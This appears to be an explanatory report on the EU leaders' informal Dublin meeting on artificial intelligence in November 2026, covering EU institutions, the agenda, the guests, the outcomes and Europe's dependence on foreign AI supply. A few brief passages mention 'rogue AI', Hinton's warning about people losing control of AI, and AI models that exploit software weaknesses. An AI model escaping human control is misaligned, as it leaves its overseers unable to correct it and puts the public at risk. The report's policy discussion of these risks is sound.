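# The EU leaders' first meeting devoted to artificial intelligence (Dublin, November 2026)

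## What a meeting of EU leaders is, and whether this was the first on AI

On 13 November 2026 the leaders of the European Union's 27 member states met in Dublin to discuss artificial intelligence (AI). António Costa, the President of the European Council, had been planning the debate since the summer. Politico reported the plan on 21 July. According to RANE's *EU leaders to hold first dedicated AI debate by year end* (2026), preparations were then under way and the agenda was still open. The leaders adopted no formal conclusions in Dublin and will return to the subject on 5 February 2027.

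Reporters mostly called the meeting the EU's first AI summit, but neither "summit" nor "first" is quite right. "Summit" suggests a body that takes decisions, and "first" suggests that the leaders had ignored AI while the EU wrote a law on it.

### The European Council

The European Council consists of the 27 heads of state or government, its own President and the President of the European Commission. Most countries send a prime minister, but a few, including France, send a president. Under Article 15 of the Treaty on European Union, the European Council sets the Union's general political direction but has no legislative role, so the leaders cannot pass, amend or repeal a law on AI. The Commission proposed the AI Act of 2024, the EU's main law on the subject, and national ministers and the European Parliament amended and adopted it.

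EU leaders can ask for legislation, but they cannot pass it themselves. Their meeting of 23 October 2025 is a fair example. *Outcome of the meetings of EU leaders, 23 October 2025* (Drachenberg, Papunen and Vieira Ferreira, 2025), written for the European Parliament's research service, reviews the results. The leaders asked lawmakers to speed up work on a package of simpler sustainability rules. They also asked the Commission for a plan on affordable housing and told environment ministers to find a compromise on the EU's 2040 climate target. Parliament had just rejected its own negotiating mandate on the sustainability rules, but its President, Roberta Metsola, assured the leaders that it would still deliver.

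These requests still have influence because the leaders who make them run the national governments, whose ministers then vote on the laws.

The European Council normally decides by consensus rather than by vote, so a single government can block a text. At that same October 2025 meeting, Hungary refused to endorse a text on Ukraine. The official conclusions therefore recorded only that the leaders had discussed the war and spoken with President Zelenskyy, and the other 26 leaders set out their support in a separate text, the fourth time they had needed to do so. The leaders also put off until December a decision on using up to €140 billion of immobilised Russian assets for loans to Ukraine, because Belgium, where the securities depository Euroclear holds €183 billion of such assets, judged the guarantees on offer insufficient. Any firm line on AI spending or AI rules could be blocked in the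 same way.

The President's main power is over the agenda. The leaders elect him for two and a half years, renewable once. He holds no national office, has no vote and runs no ministry, but he convenes and chairs the meetings and proposes what they should discuss. In *Informal EU leaders' retreat of 12 February 2026*, Costa (2026) told the leaders that the year before, "I chose to dedicate an informal brainstorming of Leaders to Defence", and that he now wanted to give the same push to competitiveness. The leaders also influence the agenda. According to Drachenberg and colleagues, 19 of them had written to him the previous October to call for a special meeting on competitiveness in February 2026, and he held one that month. A President who wants a debate on AI therefore needs the leaders to support it, or at least not to object.

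### The Council of the EU, the Commission and Ireland

The Council of the EU is a separate body, despite the name. It brings together national ministers, who vary by subject, and adopts EU laws together with the European Parliament. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект уперше стане окремою темою саміту лідерів ЄС* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of Politico's story, mistakenly says that the "Council of the EU" contains the 27 heads of government and will now have its say on AI. The Council of the EU can change the AI Act if the Commission proposes it and Parliament agrees, but the leaders meeting in Dublin could not do so under any circumstances.

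Member states take turns chairing the Council of the EU for six months each, and Ireland held this presidency from July to December 2026. Irish ministers therefore chaired meetings of EU ministers that autumn, and Ireland could steer negotiations on pending laws. Ireland did not chair the leaders' meeting, however. The Irish presidency's official page for 13 November, *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government*, lists the department of the Taoiseach (the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin) as organiser and the President of the European Council, António Costa, as chair. Martin was the host, and Costa ran the discussion. Until the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009, the leader of the country holding the presidency did both jobs, which may be why people still speak of an "Irish" summit.

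The European Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes laws and enforces some of them, including the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which companies build into chatbots and agents. Its President, Ursula von der Leyen, sits in the European Council without a vote, and she attended the Dublin meeting. Nearly all EU legislation has to start with a Commission proposal, so most of what the leaders want on AI can become law only if the Commission proposes it.

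### Formal and informal meetings

The treaty requires the European Council to meet twice every six months, and its President can call special meetings. These formal meetings normally take place in Brussels and produce a document called conclusions. The President's staff draft it in advance, national diplomats negotiate the wording, and the leaders settle any remaining disagreements. Conclusions are not law, but the Commission and the ministers treat what they say almost as an instruction, and governments cite them to each other for years.

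An informal meeting brings together the same people as a formal one but adopts no conclusions. The country holding the presidency often hosts it. Before the Dublin meeting, the Irish presidency described its purpose as "open political discussion and strategic reflection". Leaders can speak more freely when they do not have to defend the exact wording of a text, and a President can test their views on a subject before anyone has to commit. Without conclusions, though, it can be hard to say afterwards what they agreed.

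Ukraine was the other subject in Dublin, and accounts of what the leaders had decided on it differed that same day. Costa said they had agreed on a European team for peace talks with Russia, while the European Council's own summary of the meeting called the team a proposal. EconoTimes' *Costa Says EU Leaders Agreed on Ukraine Talks Team in Dublin* (2026) noted the discrepancy within hours. Formal conclusions would have given everyone a single wording. Likewise, what Costa, von der Leyen or a national leader said about AI after the meeting is that person's account of the discussion or that person's own plan, and it does not commit the 27 member states.

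Leaders can agree on a text at an informal meeting if they want one. They issued declarations from Versailles in March 2022, on defence, energy and the economy after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and from Granada in October 2023. The lack of a formal text on AI in Dublin followed from the informal format Costa chose, but that format did not rule one out.

Strictly speaking, then, the 13 November meeting was not a meeting of the European Council. Its official title, on the European Council's *Informal meeting of heads of state or government* (2026) page, omits the body's name. In practice hardly anyone keeps to the distinction, including President Costa. His invitation to the leaders for Cyprus, *Informal meeting of heads of state or government of 23-24 April 2026*, has the same form of title but a few lines later calls the gathering "our informal European Council meeting". It is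 acceptable to call the Dublin meeting a "European Council summit" as long as nobody infers that the European Council decided something there.

### Was it the first?

Sources differ in how strongly they claim that this was the leaders' first meeting on AI. Costa's invitation made the weakest claim, that "a first dedicated discussion, at leaders' level, is now needed", as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*. The European Council used nearly the same wording on the day, "dedicated strategic discussion", according to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026). In the summer, Semafor's *EU leaders to discuss AI later this year* had made the slightly stronger claim that it would be a first dedicated *meeting*. The summary at the top of Euronews' *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders’ first AI summit* (2026)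 left out "dedicated" and called it the leaders' "first AI discussion".

That last version is wrong, since leaders had been adopting text about AI for nine years. Whether this meeting was the first depends on what counts as "dedicated". A reasonable test is whether AI was a separate item on the leaders' agenda or was listed with other items under a broader heading such as digital policy or competitiveness.

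The strongest other candidate for the first such meeting is the Tallinn Digital Summit of 29 September 2017. Estonia, which was known for its digital government, held the presidency at the time, and its prime minister, Jüri Ratas, invited the EU's leaders to spend a day on digital matters. Like the Dublin meeting, the summit was informal, but it covered the whole digital field, including online public services, cybersecurity, the free movement of data and the taxation of internet companies. AI was discussed as one emerging trend among these. Tallinn could be called the first if AI is counted as simply a part of digital policy, but not if the meeting had to be devoted to AI.

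After Tallinn, the leaders addressed AI in writing at their formal meeting on 19 October 2017. They adopted conclusions that named AI, along with blockchain, as a trend the EU should address urgently, and invited the Commission to put forward a European approach to AI by early 2018. This hardly counts as a discussion of AI, since the subject took up only a sentence or two in a long section on "digital Europe", in a document that also covered migration, defence and foreign policy. But the Commission did publish an approach in April 2018, close to the deadline, and a discussion without conclusions can't be expected to produce such a result.

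In May 2018 the leaders discussed innovation and digital policy in general terms over dinner in Sofia. The special European Council of 1 and 2 October 2020 went into more detail. In its conclusions, the leaders called for the EU to become a global leader in secure, trustworthy and ethical AI. They asked the Commission for ways to raise public and private investment in AI, better coordination between European research centres, and a clear, objective definition of "high-risk" AI systems. The Commission had already suggested a high-risk category in a white paper in February 2020. The definition later became central to the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021 and which puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. The October 2020 conclusions cover AI more fully than any of the other earlier texts, but AI was only one part of the meeting's digital discussion, and the agenda also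 included Turkey, the eastern Mediterranean, Belarus, China, the single market and industrial policy.

Five years later, AI's share had, if anything, shrunk. Competitiveness was a central topic at the formal meeting in October 2025, and it covered three themes: cutting red tape, the green transition and a "sovereign digital transition", meaning one that makes Europe less dependent on foreign technology. Simplification took up most of the debate. On AI, Drachenberg and colleagues report only that the leaders took note of recent initiatives on AI and quantum technology and called for ambition. The leaders also discussed housing for the first time that day, as a separate item, and ended by asking the Commission to publish its housing plan swiftly. They did not hold a dedicated discussion of AI until a year later, at an informal meeting.

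The retreat of 12 February 2026 is harder to classify because retreats produce so few documents. Costa invited the leaders to discuss strengthening the single market "in a new geoeconomic context". AI probably came up during a day of talks on European competitiveness, but it was not the stated subject, so the retreat does not count under the test used here.

This fits Politico's account in July, as relayed by InternetUA, that digital questions had seldom reached the leaders' agenda, and then mostly within wider debates about the economy. That is odd, because AI had often come up when the EU met other countries. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* of international summits addressing AI has 28 entries between June 2020 and June 2026, from a leaders' meeting with South Korea to the G7, the G20 and a summit with Armenia. At most of these, the presidents of the European Council and the Commission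 spoke for the Union. Europe's representatives had been reaching agreements on AI with outsiders for six years before the 27 leaders gave the subject its own place on their agenda.

Costa's claim stands as he worded it. The published agendas and conclusions show no earlier occasion when AI was its own item, though they might not record a private conversation.

The stronger claim, that the whole meeting was devoted to AI, is only partly true. AI was the reason the leaders met in Dublin, but it did not take up the whole day. *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026* (Costa, 2026), the notice accompanying the invitation of 3 November, gave AI as the subject. By the time of the meeting, the European Council was announcing a discussion of "AI and support for Ukraine", and Euronews expected a row over who should speak for Europe in the peace talks to dominate.

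### Three events easily mistaken for it

Autumn 2026 was crowded with gatherings of this sort, two of them in the same city and one in the same building.

The European Political Community met at the Convention Centre Dublin on 12 November, the day before the EU leaders did. It is a loose forum, begun in 2022, for leaders from across the continent, including those of non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom and Ukraine. The Irish presidency's *Meeting of the European Political Community (EPC)* describes it as a place for informal political and strategic discussion, and it makes no EU policy. Stanciuc reports that about 50 leaders came and that Martin called it the biggest gathering of international leaders Ireland had ever hosted. Stanciuc's article is about the AI meeting, but the photograph above it shows the leaders who met the day before.

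The event most likely to be confused with the leaders' meeting is Ireland's International AI Summit, a conference held in Dublin on 14 October that also issued a declaration. The Irish enterprise department organised it as a showpiece of the presidency. The Irish presidency's *International AI Summit* page describes a guest list of heads of government, chief executives, investors and academics, with keynote speeches and panels on the theme "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness". It also promotes Ireland as the country where eight leading providers of foundational AI models have their main EU establishment. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, gave the opening address at the Royal Dublin Society, according to The Irish Times (2026). Virkkunen said that hacking incidents and "rogue AI" undermine trust in the technology, and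 a co-founder of Google DeepMind described recent incidents as "early warning shots", according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026).

This conference produced the Dublin Declaration on trustworthy, safe and sovereign AI, which has six points. Kitson (2026), in *Dublin declares AI is a good thing*, predicted that people would remember the summit only for that text. Despite its name, the declaration is not the missing conclusions of the leaders' meeting, because it came from a different event a month earlier.

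The October summit also drew criticism over whom and what it left out. Malone (2026), director of the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, wrote to the enterprise department in June, four months before the event, in *Human rights and Equality Considerations in the International AI Summit 2026 Programme*. She complained that the preliminary programme showed no consideration of fundamental rights and that a letter she had sent about this in April had gone unanswered. A separate complaint was that civil society had no speakers.

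The Commission's Apply AI Summit followed in Brussels on 17 November, four days after the leaders left. It is named after the Commission's strategy for getting European companies and public bodies to use AI, and it closed the "European AI innovation month" that the Irish conference had opened.

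## How the plan became the Dublin meeting, and what happened there

Politico published "Europe's 27 leaders to take on AI — finally" on 21 July. RANE summarised it on 22 July and InternetUA retold it at length the next day, so accounts that date it to August are wrong. Costa could choose the formal European Council meeting on 15 October, the informal one in Ireland on 13 November, or the formal one on 17 December.

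### Why the leaders took up AI in 2026

The "finally" in the headline was a dig at the leaders for taking so long, and Politico expected others to make the same complaint. The delay was partly due to the US war with Iran, which had left little time for other subjects at the leaders' meetings in the first half of the year.

According to the story InternetUA relays, the most concrete reason for acting was security. AI companies had built models that can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and governments that had left AI to their digital regulators began to treat it as a matter of national security. National security is among the matters presidents and prime ministers are least willing to leave to Brussels, so they had a reason to take up AI themselves.

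Europe's dependence on the United States was another reason. In June Washington had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026). In July Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, warned that AI was becoming a geopolitical weapon and that Europe could lose access to strategic capabilities unless it developed its own alternatives faster. The US secretary of state told diplomats to play down the idea that Washington holds a "kill switch" over AI, according to Semafor. Meanwhile, the Commission was negotiating with the US for continued access to the best models, a month after presenting a package meant to make Europe less dependent on American technology.

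Others already had proposals for governing AI. At a conference in Shanghai attended by more than two dozen countries, Xi Jinping called for wider cooperation and presented China as the leader of a new global order in AI. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led body to set standards for testing AI models. The EU's 27 leaders had not yet discussed either proposal among themselves.

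Costa was also under pressure within the EU. In late June dozens of members of the European Parliament wrote to him asking for a special summit on AI as soon as possible. They called AI the most significant structural transformation of the era and wanted the leaders to discuss innovation, security, ethics, and AI's social, environmental and geopolitical effects. Volt, a small pan-European party, had also called for such a summit before Politico's story appeared. In mid-July about a hundred experts backed the idea in a report on frontier AI that the Commission had requested. They argued that their other recommendations depended on sustained attention at the highest political level.

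Costa promised the debate before the experts' report came out, so the report can't have prompted it. On 2 July, after meeting the French economist Philippe Aghion, he said that he would propose the subject for one of the next European Council meetings. The parliamentarians' letter, from a few days earlier, may have played a part. He also said then that AI had to develop alongside ethics and with respect for Europe's digital sovereignty and social model. Later that month he met a group of European experts, including Audrey Herblin-Stoop, the leading lobbyist of the French AI company Mistral. Afterwards he called for stronger digital sovereignty, more investment and more training, while protecting European values. These remarks covered much of what became the November agenda.

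The agenda was broader than the leaders' earlier comments on AI had suggested, as those were mostly about simplifying the rules. In June 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, became one of the first leaders to call for a pause on a central part of the AI Act, and his Belgian counterpart, Bart De Wever, complained in a book that Europe over-regulates AI.

Even with Costa's promise, the leaders did not hurry. Politico cited research from earlier in the year that found the difficulty of the tasks AI models can handle was doubling every seven months. That estimate is now out of date. In November 2026, the evaluator METR put the doubling time for the length of such tasks at about 3.6 months in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". At that rate, the time between Politico's story and the Dublin meeting was long enough for one doubling.

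### The choice of Dublin

Ireland had long planned to host an informal meeting in November (Carolan, 2026, *Europe's AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit*). Costa had to choose its subject, and on 15 October, one of the three possible dates, the news outlet Rapporteur reported that it would be AI and its effects on the economy and society. RIA Novosti's *Неформальный саммит ЕС в Дублине посвятят ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of that report, gives the meeting's date as 12 November, the day of the larger European Political Community gathering.

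Choosing an informal meeting meant giving up the written conclusions that a debate in October or December could have produced. It also departed from Costa's promise in July of a European Council meeting. But formal meetings have crowded agendas, and AI had received little more than a mention at the one in October 2025. In Dublin, leaders could spend most of a day on it.

Rapporteur also reported that the leaders would discuss the EU's next long-term budget at an extra summit on 26 November. Costa hoped to narrow their differences there before trying for a deal in December. In Dublin, every leader could favour spending more on AI without saying what their own country would pay or which other programme should shrink, because those questions would not come up until the budget summit 13 days later.

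Dublin was a slightly awkward place to discuss technological independence, since many of the largest American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

### The invitation letter and the agenda

Costa sent his invitation on Tuesday 3 November and announced the meeting on X that evening. He wrote that the leaders would discuss how the EU could "strengthen its competitiveness and AI sovereignty" and contribute to international cooperation on governing AI.

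The press printed two versions of the main sentence in the letter. Stanciuc and Carolan quote the English text. In Stanciuc's article, Costa says a discussion is "now needed", and Carolan, who links to the letter itself, quotes him on the "opportunities presented by AI" and its "transformative effect on our economies and societies". The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026), written with the Belgian news agency Belga, quotes him as saying that a discussion is "now necessary" on the opportunities "offered by AI" and its "transformative impact". The Belga version was probably translated into another language and back, but its meaning is essentially the same.

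The agenda began with talks by two guests, Arthur Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton. Mensch is the chief executive of Mistral, widely considered Europe's leading developer of AI models. Hinton did much of the early research behind today's AI and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers. The Brussels Times calls him a physicist, but he is a computer scientist whose Nobel Prize was in physics.

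A two-part discussion followed the talks. Carolan reports that the leaders were to start with competitiveness and AI sovereignty, particularly how the EU could become a "leading and sovereign player" in the AI value chain, which runs from energy and chips to finished applications. They would then turn to risks, safety and security, and to what Europe could contribute to the international governance of advanced AI.

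Carolan reads this division as a sign of a tension in EU technology policy. The current Commission worries a great deal about Europe's failure to produce AI companies that can compete with the market leaders, and Ireland had made competitiveness one of the three themes of its presidency. But concern about AI safety was also growing, and the EU had spent the previous decade passing laws to bring technology companies under control. Each concern got its own half of the discussion, although the hard questions, such as whether Europe should build the most advanced models as fast as it can, involve both.

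### The steering note

The leaders also received a steering note, a short paper that sets out what the President would like them to discuss. EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026) reports that the note started from the fact that companies based outside Europe supply the main inputs to AI: computing power, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models. The note linked a stronger European position to public and private investment, new infrastructure, and clean, affordable energy.

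So the note presented AI to the leaders largely as a problem of supply. That was a reasonable way to prepare a discussion of sovereignty, but it favoured paying for more data centres and models. Someone who thinks European companies are too slow to use the AI they can already buy would start with adoption instead. The leaders also discussed wider use of AI by businesses and public administrations.

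The parliamentarians who wrote to Costa in June wanted the leaders to consider the environmental side of AI. But the note, as EconoTimes describes it, presents energy as something AI developers need more of, at a lower price.

Estonia and Finland sent a joint letter before the meeting, urging the EU to "establish EU-level arrangements for responding to serious AI incidents". They also argued for developing advanced AI as well as governing it responsibly. eNCA's *EU leaders to hold first ever talks on AI in Dublin* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, quotes from the letter. The Estonian prime minister, Kristen Michal, compared dependence on foreign AI with Europe's past reliance on outside suppliers of fossil fuels and critical minerals. "We should not make the same mistake," he told AFP. The proposal on incidents was unusually specific for this meeting, because one could check later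 whether the EU had carried it out.

James Green, a researcher at the Centre for European Reform think tank, told AFP that the EU needed "an all-of-the-above strategy". He wanted it to improve the business case for developing AI in Europe, gain more leverage to secure access to the best models, encourage responsible use, and limit harm through regulation and international partnerships. Costa's agenda was similarly broad. Such a list does not help governments with limited money and political attention decide what to do first or what to give up, though it is hard to object to any single item.

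### What Mensch and Hinton contributed

Both guests took part in the discussion, according to Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026). The leaders met in private, and very little of what the two men told them has become public. The men's assigned topics and public positions are therefore a better guide to what they said than any account of the session.

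Mensch was there to talk about Europe's place in global AI and how to develop more European AI. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, called during 2026 for AI development to slow down, his company, Mistral, objected and urged Europe to press ahead. He knows the obstacles to building AI models in Europe as well as anyone, so the leaders had reason to listen to him. But he also had a direct interest in what they decided, because Mistral's models lag behind American and Chinese ones and the company stands to gain from European money and customers. Its lobbyist had already been among the experts who met Costa in July. It would have been useful to hear as well from a company that buys AI, or from an economist who doubts that Europe should build its own.

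Hinton covered the wider effect of AI on society, including safety, cybersecurity and jobs. Burne (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*, reported his warning about what would happen if people could not control AI. It is not clear whether he used the word "toast" to the leaders or only in public. He was giving a familiar warning to a new audience. He and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had been prominent in raising such concerns since the months after ChatGPT's release in 2022.

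Mensch and Hinton could have had a substantive debate in front of the leaders. If Hinton is right about the danger, Mistral's advice to press ahead is reckless unless someone finds a way to keep advanced systems under control. But a European slowdown, if Mistral is right, would leave the continent more dependent on others and do little to reduce the risk, because American and Chinese companies would carry on. Xinhua and AFP, however, both linked Mensch to the economic discussion and Hinton to the one on society and security. Under that plan, each would have addressed mainly his own half of the problem, leaving the leaders to connect the two themselves.

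### What else was on the leaders' minds

The leaders arrived during what Carolan describes as a tense week in Ireland. A bomb threat by email had forced the national broadcaster, RTÉ, to evacuate its Dublin campus and take its live radio programmes off the air for more than an hour. Some schools evacuated after similar threats the day before the two gatherings began, and hoaxes disrupted dozens of Ryanair flights across Europe. Hackers had also attacked the refrigeration systems of supermarkets, including 13 shops in Ireland. Irish officials feared a connection with the presidency and the week's meetings, and the police mounted the largest security operation in the history of the state. Cybersecurity was already on the leaders' agenda.

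Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had just resigned over a personal scandal that included an allegation of Chinese espionage, and technology shares fell around the world on 12 November. An EU official told AFP that Nvidia was not formally on the agenda but that leaders would probably want to discuss what the scandal meant for security. The news was directly relevant to the dependence described in the steering note, because Nvidia is one of the most important companies in AI.

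### The dispute over Ukraine

The larger distraction was the war in Ukraine. President Zelenskyy was in Dublin for the European Political Community meeting, and the American envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner flew in to see him after talks with Vladimir Putin in Moscow. Stanciuc reports that Ukraine was then added to the leaders' programme alongside AI. The leaders were due to review recent peace talks in Abu Dhabi and discuss what security guarantees Europe could offer if there was a ceasefire.

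They also had to settle who should speak for Europe in the negotiations, which is difficult because there are several candidates. Costa represents the EU abroad at leaders' level, and von der Leyen runs the Commission, which prepares sanctions and much of the financial aid. The largest countries have armies and their own contacts in Washington. The United Kingdom is important to Ukraine's defence but is no longer in the EU, and smaller member states don't like others negotiating on their behalf.

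On the Friday afternoon Costa announced that the EU institutions would form a negotiating team with Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland, five members of the "coalition of the willing", the group of countries that support Ukraine. He said Europe had to speak with "one clear and united voice", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Von der Leyen specified that the institutions were the European Council and the Commission. The team would therefore have seven participants, and 23 of the 27 member states would have no seat of their own.

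The leaders still held their AI discussion, with both guests. People may well remember the meeting by the Euronews headline that the row "hijacks" the summit, but Euronews published that story at seven in the morning, Brussels time, before the discussion had taken place. AI clearly lost press attention, because reporters had a peace process to write about, with American envoys in town, and the AI debate ended without conclusions.

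### What came out of the day

As Xinhua's headline puts it, the leaders "discuss" AI competitiveness but "agree" on a Ukraine team. The table lists the day's outcomes.

| Outcome | Who stated it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A European team for the Ukraine talks | Costa and von der Leyen | Agreed, according to Costa; a proposal, according to the European Council's summary |
| More public and private investment in AI, faster adoption, fewer critical dependencies | Costa | A shared direction, with no agreed text, sums or deadlines |
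| A second leaders' discussion of AI at Alden Biesen, Belgium, on 5 February 2027 | Costa | A date for more discussion |
| AI's effects on society as a central theme of the EU's 2027 Social Summit | Costa | His announcement |
| A proposal for financing technological sovereignty | Von der Leyen | A Commission plan, promised for the next meeting |
| A "Tech Creators" meeting of European technology leaders in Paris on 2 December | Macron | A French and Dutch initiative |
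| A 22nd package of sanctions on Russia and a plan for Ukraine's 2027 financing gap | Von der Leyen | Commission plans, promised before the summit of 26 and 27 November |
| AI's effects on fundamental and children's rights, democracy, jobs, market concentration and cybersecurity | EconoTimes | Discussed only |

The return to AI in February is the closest thing to a joint decision on the subject, and even that needed little agreement because the President sets the agenda. It partly meets the experts' July request for sustained attention.

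Costa spoke about both halves of the agenda afterwards. He said that Europe would need substantial new funding to catch up and that the next long-term budget would be decisive, above all the proposed European Competitiveness Fund. He also stressed supervision and international cooperation. "Without trust, AI strategy cannot succeed," he said. This argument reconciles the two halves by making safety a condition for success in business. It may be true of businesses and hospitals that hesitate to use AI because they do not trust it. It is less helpful when a precaution slows down a European developer and its foreign competitors do not take it, and the leaders are most likely to disagree about such cases.

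Von der Leyen talked mostly about money. She cited Commission figures of about €30 billion expected for seven AI gigafactories and an estimated €500 billion or more for Europe's wider technological ambitions. The 27 governments did not commit to either figure. EconoTimes notes that the leaders did not say in their account how governments and private investors would share the cost.

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, wrote on X that Europe should invest more and decide faster, and that its AI companies should find computing power, capital and customers at home. The call for customers at home is the most far-reaching. Governments can pay for data centres, but to guarantee customers they would have to favour European suppliers when they buy AI, or persuade private companies to do so, even where an American product is better or cheaper. Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, would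 host the Paris meeting themselves without waiting for the other 25 governments, whose agreement they did not need.

The public record of the AI debate consists almost entirely of what these three people said. Reporters did not quote the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, or the host, Micheál Martin, on what they had argued about AI at the meeting. Germany and Italy are among the EU's largest economies, and no plan for European AI on the scale von der Leyen described could work without them. Costa spoke of supervision in general terms that committed nobody to building anything, and he reported no decision on the incident arrangements that Estonia and Finland had proposed.

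## AI sovereignty: what it means and how far Europe is from it

AI sovereignty is the ability to build, obtain and use AI without a foreign government or company being able to cut it off or dictate the terms. Costa placed it alongside competitiveness in the first half of the Dublin discussion. Sovereignty comes in degrees, and a country can have it for some uses but not others. A tax office that translates forms with a small model on its own computers has far more of it than a bank that relies on the newest American model to find holes in its software.

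European governments came closest to an official definition a year before Dublin, at a summit that France and Germany held in Berlin. In the *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), they described digital sovereignty as the ability to act autonomously and "freely choose their own solutions", while working with foreign partners where possible, and said it "does not mean isolation or protectionism". In a note to other ministers, the Council of the European Union's *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), France and Germany gave as their reason that Europe depends on "a limited number of international providers" in strategic digital fields. Almost any government can accept the declaration's definition, because it leaves open which foreign suppliers Europe should keep.

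### Ownership, substitutes and legal control

People use the word for at least three different aims, and the costs differ enormously.

The most ambitious aim is for European companies to own and run every link of the AI value chain. The leaders do not seem to want this, as Costa's statement after the meeting covered only part of the chain. He said that Europe could become a leading and sovereign player "in key areas of the AI value chain", according to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Put Investment and AI Value Chains at Center* (2026).

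A cheaper aim is to have a substitute for every link in the supply chain, so that a hospital or ministry can change supplier before an interruption does much harm. The substitute can be foreign, but it must be beyond the control of whoever caused the interruption. A second American cloud company would help if the first went bankrupt, but not if the US government ordered American companies to cut off service.

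Legal control aims to ensure that European law decides how AI in Europe works and who may see the data, and that no foreign law can override it. Putting the servers in Europe isn't enough, because a US law of 2018, the CLOUD Act, lets American authorities demand data from American companies even if it is stored in Frankfurt. The US government dislikes European attempts to change this. According to CP24's *US orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026), the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told diplomats in a cable of 18 February to oppose laws that keep data at home, arguing that they would "disrupt global data flows" and limit AI and cloud services.

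Self-sufficiency means buying nothing from abroad, which is close to the ownership aim but much stricter than the other two. A country that imports all its gas can still be fairly secure if it has pipelines from several neighbours, and the same could be true of AI.

Competitiveness is how well a country's companies do against foreign rivals. A German carmaker that uses an American AI model to design cars faster becomes more competitive but also more dependent. A ministry that switches to a slower European system gives up speed to become less dependent. Sovereignty and competitiveness support each other only if the European product eventually becomes good enough that people would choose it even if it weren't European.

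### Europe's position in the AI value chain

The inputs that the steering note described as coming from outside Europe make up most of the chain. The table gives rough figures, all published in 2025, from the European Court of Auditors (chips), the US Federal Reserve (computing power), Synergy Research Group (cloud services) and Stanford University's AI Index (models). The count of models is especially dated.

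| Link | Europe's position | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Renewables and nuclear power produce about 70% of EU electricity, but the EU imports more than half of its energy overall | European utilities for electricity; Norway and the US for much of the gas |
| Chips | About 10% of the world market by value, and almost none of the most advanced AI chips | Nvidia (US) designs them; TSMC (Taiwan) makes them |
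| Data centres | About 5% of the world's high-end AI computing power, against about three quarters in the US | European operators and American cloud companies, both using mostly Nvidia chips |
| Cloud services | European companies hold about 15% of the European market | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with about 70% between them |
| Models | 3 of the notable models of 2024, against 40 from the US and 15 from China | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; Alibaba and DeepSeek for models that anyone can download |
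| Applications | Strong in business and industrial software, such as SAP's; weak in office and consumer software | Microsoft and Google, among many others |

Energy is the part of the AI supply chain where Europe is most sovereign, since no foreign government can switch off a Danish wind farm. European data centres face high electricity prices and long waits for a grid connection, but these mainly affect competitiveness rather than sovereignty.

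Europe's position on chips is worse, but it does have something Washington wants. TSMC cannot make Nvidia's best chips without machines from ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced equipment for printing circuits. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance meant to build an AI supply chain that does not depend on China. France had held out until it received informal assurances that members would not have to copy US export controls, for example on ASML's machines. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) points out that the EU got no assurance in return about its own access to advanced American chips or models. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, had made such an assurance his main request when he went to Washington to sign.

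Data centres in Europe can have foreign owners. The Japanese group SoftBank said in the spring that it intended to invest up to €75 billion in AI data centres in France, according to Agence Europe. That would greatly increase the computing power in Europe, and French courts would have jurisdiction over the buildings. But a Japanese company would own the data centres, and the chips would very likely be American.

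The Commission tried to address cloud services in its technological sovereignty package of 3 June, which includes a Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act. DeHavilland, a political monitoring company, calls the approach "managed openness", under which foreign companies can stay in the market but face stricter safeguards for sensitive public-sector work. The new chips law would no longer focus on headline production targets, and would support design, packaging and equipment as well as factories. *EU Review* (2026), from the Dublin think tank IIEA, says that the Commission wanted both to reduce dependence on US technology and to avoid a conflict with the United States, and that critics think it may achieve neither.

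Europe's strength in applications offers limited protection. A European company can write excellent software for hospitals, but if the software sends every question to an American model, it stops working when that model is unavailable.

According to EconoTimes, the steering note also said that European investors had yet to match some of the large, high-risk investments that non-EU investors often make. This affects every link, because a promising European company that can't raise enough money at home will sell shares abroad and may end up moving there.

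### The June cut-off

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending software against hackers.

The US government's order arrived three days later, on a Friday afternoon. It was an export control, a legal tool governments normally use to keep weapons and sensitive technology out of foreign hands. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called it the first known American use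 of export controls of this kind.

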